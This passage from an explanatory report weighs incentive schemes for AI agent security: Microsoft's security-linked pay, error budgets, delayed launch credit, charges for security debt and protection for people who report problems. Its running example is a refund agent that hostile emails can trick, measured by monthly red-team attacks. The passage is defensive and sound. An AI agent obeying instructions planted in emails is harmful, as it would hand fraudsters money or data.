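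Microsoft has tried rewarding security directly. In May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board criticized the company, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority, even at the expense of new features. Microsoft also announced that senior leaders' pay would partly depend on progress on its security plans. Brad Smith told Congress in June that, from the next fiscal year, one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would be based on security. In August, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in every employee's review and told managers to consider it when recommending rewards.

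Tying bonuses to security puts only a small share of a top executive's pay at stake. If individual performance determines half of a bonus, security determines a sixth of it, and most of a top executive's pay is in stock. Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for fiscal year 2024 because of the security failures, and he received about $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have earned. His total pay still rose to about $79 million. The stock gives executives some reason to prevent a breach bad enough to hurt the share price, but investors also reward growth, which usually depends on new products.

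Ordinary employees can satisfy a security criterion without making anything safer, for example by finishing required courses or describing a routine update as a security achievement. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that 99% of employees had completed its basic security courses. Like Accenture's count of log-ins, this figure measures activity and gives outsiders little evidence of results. More informatively, the same report said that the company had removed more than six million unused cloud environments and strengthened the protection of signing keys like the one hackers stole. It also said that, of 28 security objectives, five were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. But Microsoft set and graded these objectives itself, and it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the effort, so nobody can tell how much of the progress came from the change in pay.

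Outside assessments are scarce and mostly critical. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not do a follow-up review because the US government disbanded it in January 2025. That July, hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed. Senator Ron Wyden then asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence". Wyden's letter is not a technical audit, and flaws in old software may date from long before Microsoft changed its rewards.

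Recall is a better test, because Microsoft made the main decisions about its launch after Nadella's memo. This Windows feature takes frequent screenshots so that users can search their past activity. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, and researchers soon showed that an intruder could easily read the stored data. The company postponed the planned June release a few days beforehand, redesigned the feature's security, and released it widely in April 2025. The new priority on security did not prevent Microsoft from announcing an insecure product. It may have made the ten-month delay easier to accept, though bad publicity alone might have been enough to cause the delay.

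Microsoft's rewards also create competing incentives. The same reviews that cover security require employees in its developer tools division to quantify their AI use, which is much easier to measure than security.

### Error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, reward developers for reliability with the freedom to release changes. The company's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* explains that developers want to release changes, while the people who run the service want it to stay stable, and most failures follow a change. The two groups therefore agree in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure they will accept. A service that should work 99.9% of the time, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Developers can release as they like until the budget is used up, and then they must stop launching and work on reliability.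 Google's published example of such a policy makes an exception for urgent repairs and security fixes.

An error budget gives a developer who wants to launch next month a selfish reason to be careful this month. Amazon's managers also slowed changes with a 90-day "code safety reset", but they decided on it after the outages. With an error budget, the team knows the limit beforehand and can't easily argue that its launch should be an exception.

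At the refund shop, the budget might be 20 wrong refunds in any 30 days, out of about 10,000 requests. Suppose the agent normally makes 10 in that time, and a hurried update raises the rate to 40. The 30-day total then rises by one a day and uses up the budget after ten days. The team reverses the update, but the bad days don't start dropping out of the total for another 20 days. The team therefore can't launch anything for about three weeks. That is a real penalty for saving a few days of testing, and customers have lost very little.

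Serious breaches are too rare for a budget based on them to work. An agent with a 2% yearly risk of a breach has a 99.5% chance of avoiding one in any given quarter, and an agent with a 20% yearly risk still has about a 95% chance. The budget would stop the team with the riskier agent in only about one quarter out of 20, after the attacker had already taken the money or the data.

Counting breaches across many agents gives a clearer signal. A company that runs fifty agents and stops all launches after a second breach in one quarter would stop them in about 3% of quarters if every agent had the lower risk, and in about 76% if every agent had the higher risk. But careful teams would have to wait because of other teams' breaches, and each team would gain little from its own care, since it controls only one agent in fifty.

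The shop could instead base the budget on test attacks. Suppose the security engineer sends the agent 400 varied hostile emails a month and the budget allows four to succeed. The original agent, which fell for one in 20, would fall for an average of 20 a month and almost certainly exceed the limit. An agent that fell for one in 200 would stay within it in about 95% of months. As with the red-team gate, these figures hold only if the engineer keeps finding new ideas for attacks.

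Teams can game an error budget by arguing about what counts as an incident, such as by calling a wrong refund a "customer service exception". Someone outside the team should therefore classify the failures. A more basic objection is that teams may treat an unused budget as permission to take risks. Budgets for downtime are meant to work this way, but a hospital should not accept leaks of patient records because it has budget left. Google's use of error budgets shows that they are practical for reliability, but no company is known to have tested the proposal to apply them to the security of AI agents.

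### Delaying launch credit

A company could hold back the product manager's credit until the agent has run safely for a set period. This would make him a little more like the franchisee who owns the restaurant's future value. Since the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators have similarly required banks to pay part of senior staff's bonuses years later. Other rules became stricter at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the delay contributed to safety. This proposal, too, is untested for AI agents.

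How long the company must wait before awarding credit for a launch depends on how soon an attack is likely. Suppose a successful launch is worth 100 points to the product manager, or 85 if he launches two weeks late to get the narrow credential. With the broad credential, the refund agent has a 5% chance each month of a costly attack, and he loses all his credit if one happens during the wait. If the company waits one month, launching on time is worth an expected 95 points, so he won't delay. If it waits six months, launching on time is worth only about 74, so the later, safer launch is the better choice. The wait has to be longer than about three months to change his decision.

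With a 2% yearly risk of a breach, the company would have to hold back his credit for about eight years. No performance review works on that schedule, and he would probably have left by then. For rare breaches, the credit should therefore depend on things the company can check within months, such as the agent's permissions and its resistance to test attacks.

Delayed credit also gives people a reason to overlook incidents or call them something else. The company should have someone outside the team look for incidents, or the team that reports the fewest will appear to be the safest. The product manager might also launch to a few trusted customers and wait for the safe period to end before opening the agent to everyone. The company could prevent this by starting a new period whenever the agent gets more users or wider permissions.

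### Charging teams for security debt

Another untested proposal is to charge the department that benefits from an agent for the agent's security debt. At the refund shop, the broad credential has an expected fraud cost of about $2,000 a month. The shop could subtract this from the roughly $10,800 in monthly savings that the head of customer service reports. She would then see the cost every month, even if no fraudster had written. She could ask for the narrow credential, and the charge would end once it was in place. Microsoft has used an internal charge of this kind since 2012, billing its divisions for their carbon emissions.

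The risk from an insecure agent is much harder to price than carbon emissions. The estimated loss from a thousand hostile emails ranged from about $900 to $83,000, depending on which test results the shop used. A manager who faces a large charge will find an expert who prefers the lower figure. The shop could avoid some of this by setting simple standard rates, such as a single rate for any agent that can pay out unlimited sums. These rates would often be wrong, but managers would find it harder to negotiate them down.

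Charging only for known debt also rewards teams that don't look for weaknesses. The shop could add a penalty for debt that somebody else discovers. If audits find one in four hidden weaknesses each year, a team saves money on average by hiding the credential unless the penalty exceeds $96,000, four times the yearly charge of $24,000. A penalty that large could be unfair to a team that honestly missed the problem, but more frequent audits would allow a smaller one.

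People may also treat a charge as permission. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. A department with a large budget might likewise keep paying indefinitely for a broad credential. A charge suits weaknesses that the company could tolerate for a while. If a weakness could expose every customer's records, the company should forbid it, however much the team would pay.

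### Protecting people who report problems

Audit penalties and delayed credit both depend on someone finding out what went wrong, and often only the people involved know. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives its penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. At the refund shop, the administrator who copied the clerks' credential has good reason to hope that nobody finds out. A similar waiver would let him admit it a week after the launch without penalty.

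The protection should cover only honest mistakes that are reported promptly, or people could use it to excuse knowing recklessness. The company also shouldn't assume that more reports mean more problems. In a 1996 study of hospital teams, Amy Edmondson found that better-led units had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. Cutting managers' bonuses when reports rise would soon discourage reporting without reducing the number of problems.

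Legal protection covers only some of these people. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It would not protect the engineer at the refund shop, whose agent might lose her employer a lot of money but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. She would depend on her employer's own rules and on whether it still gives good reviews to people who delay launches.
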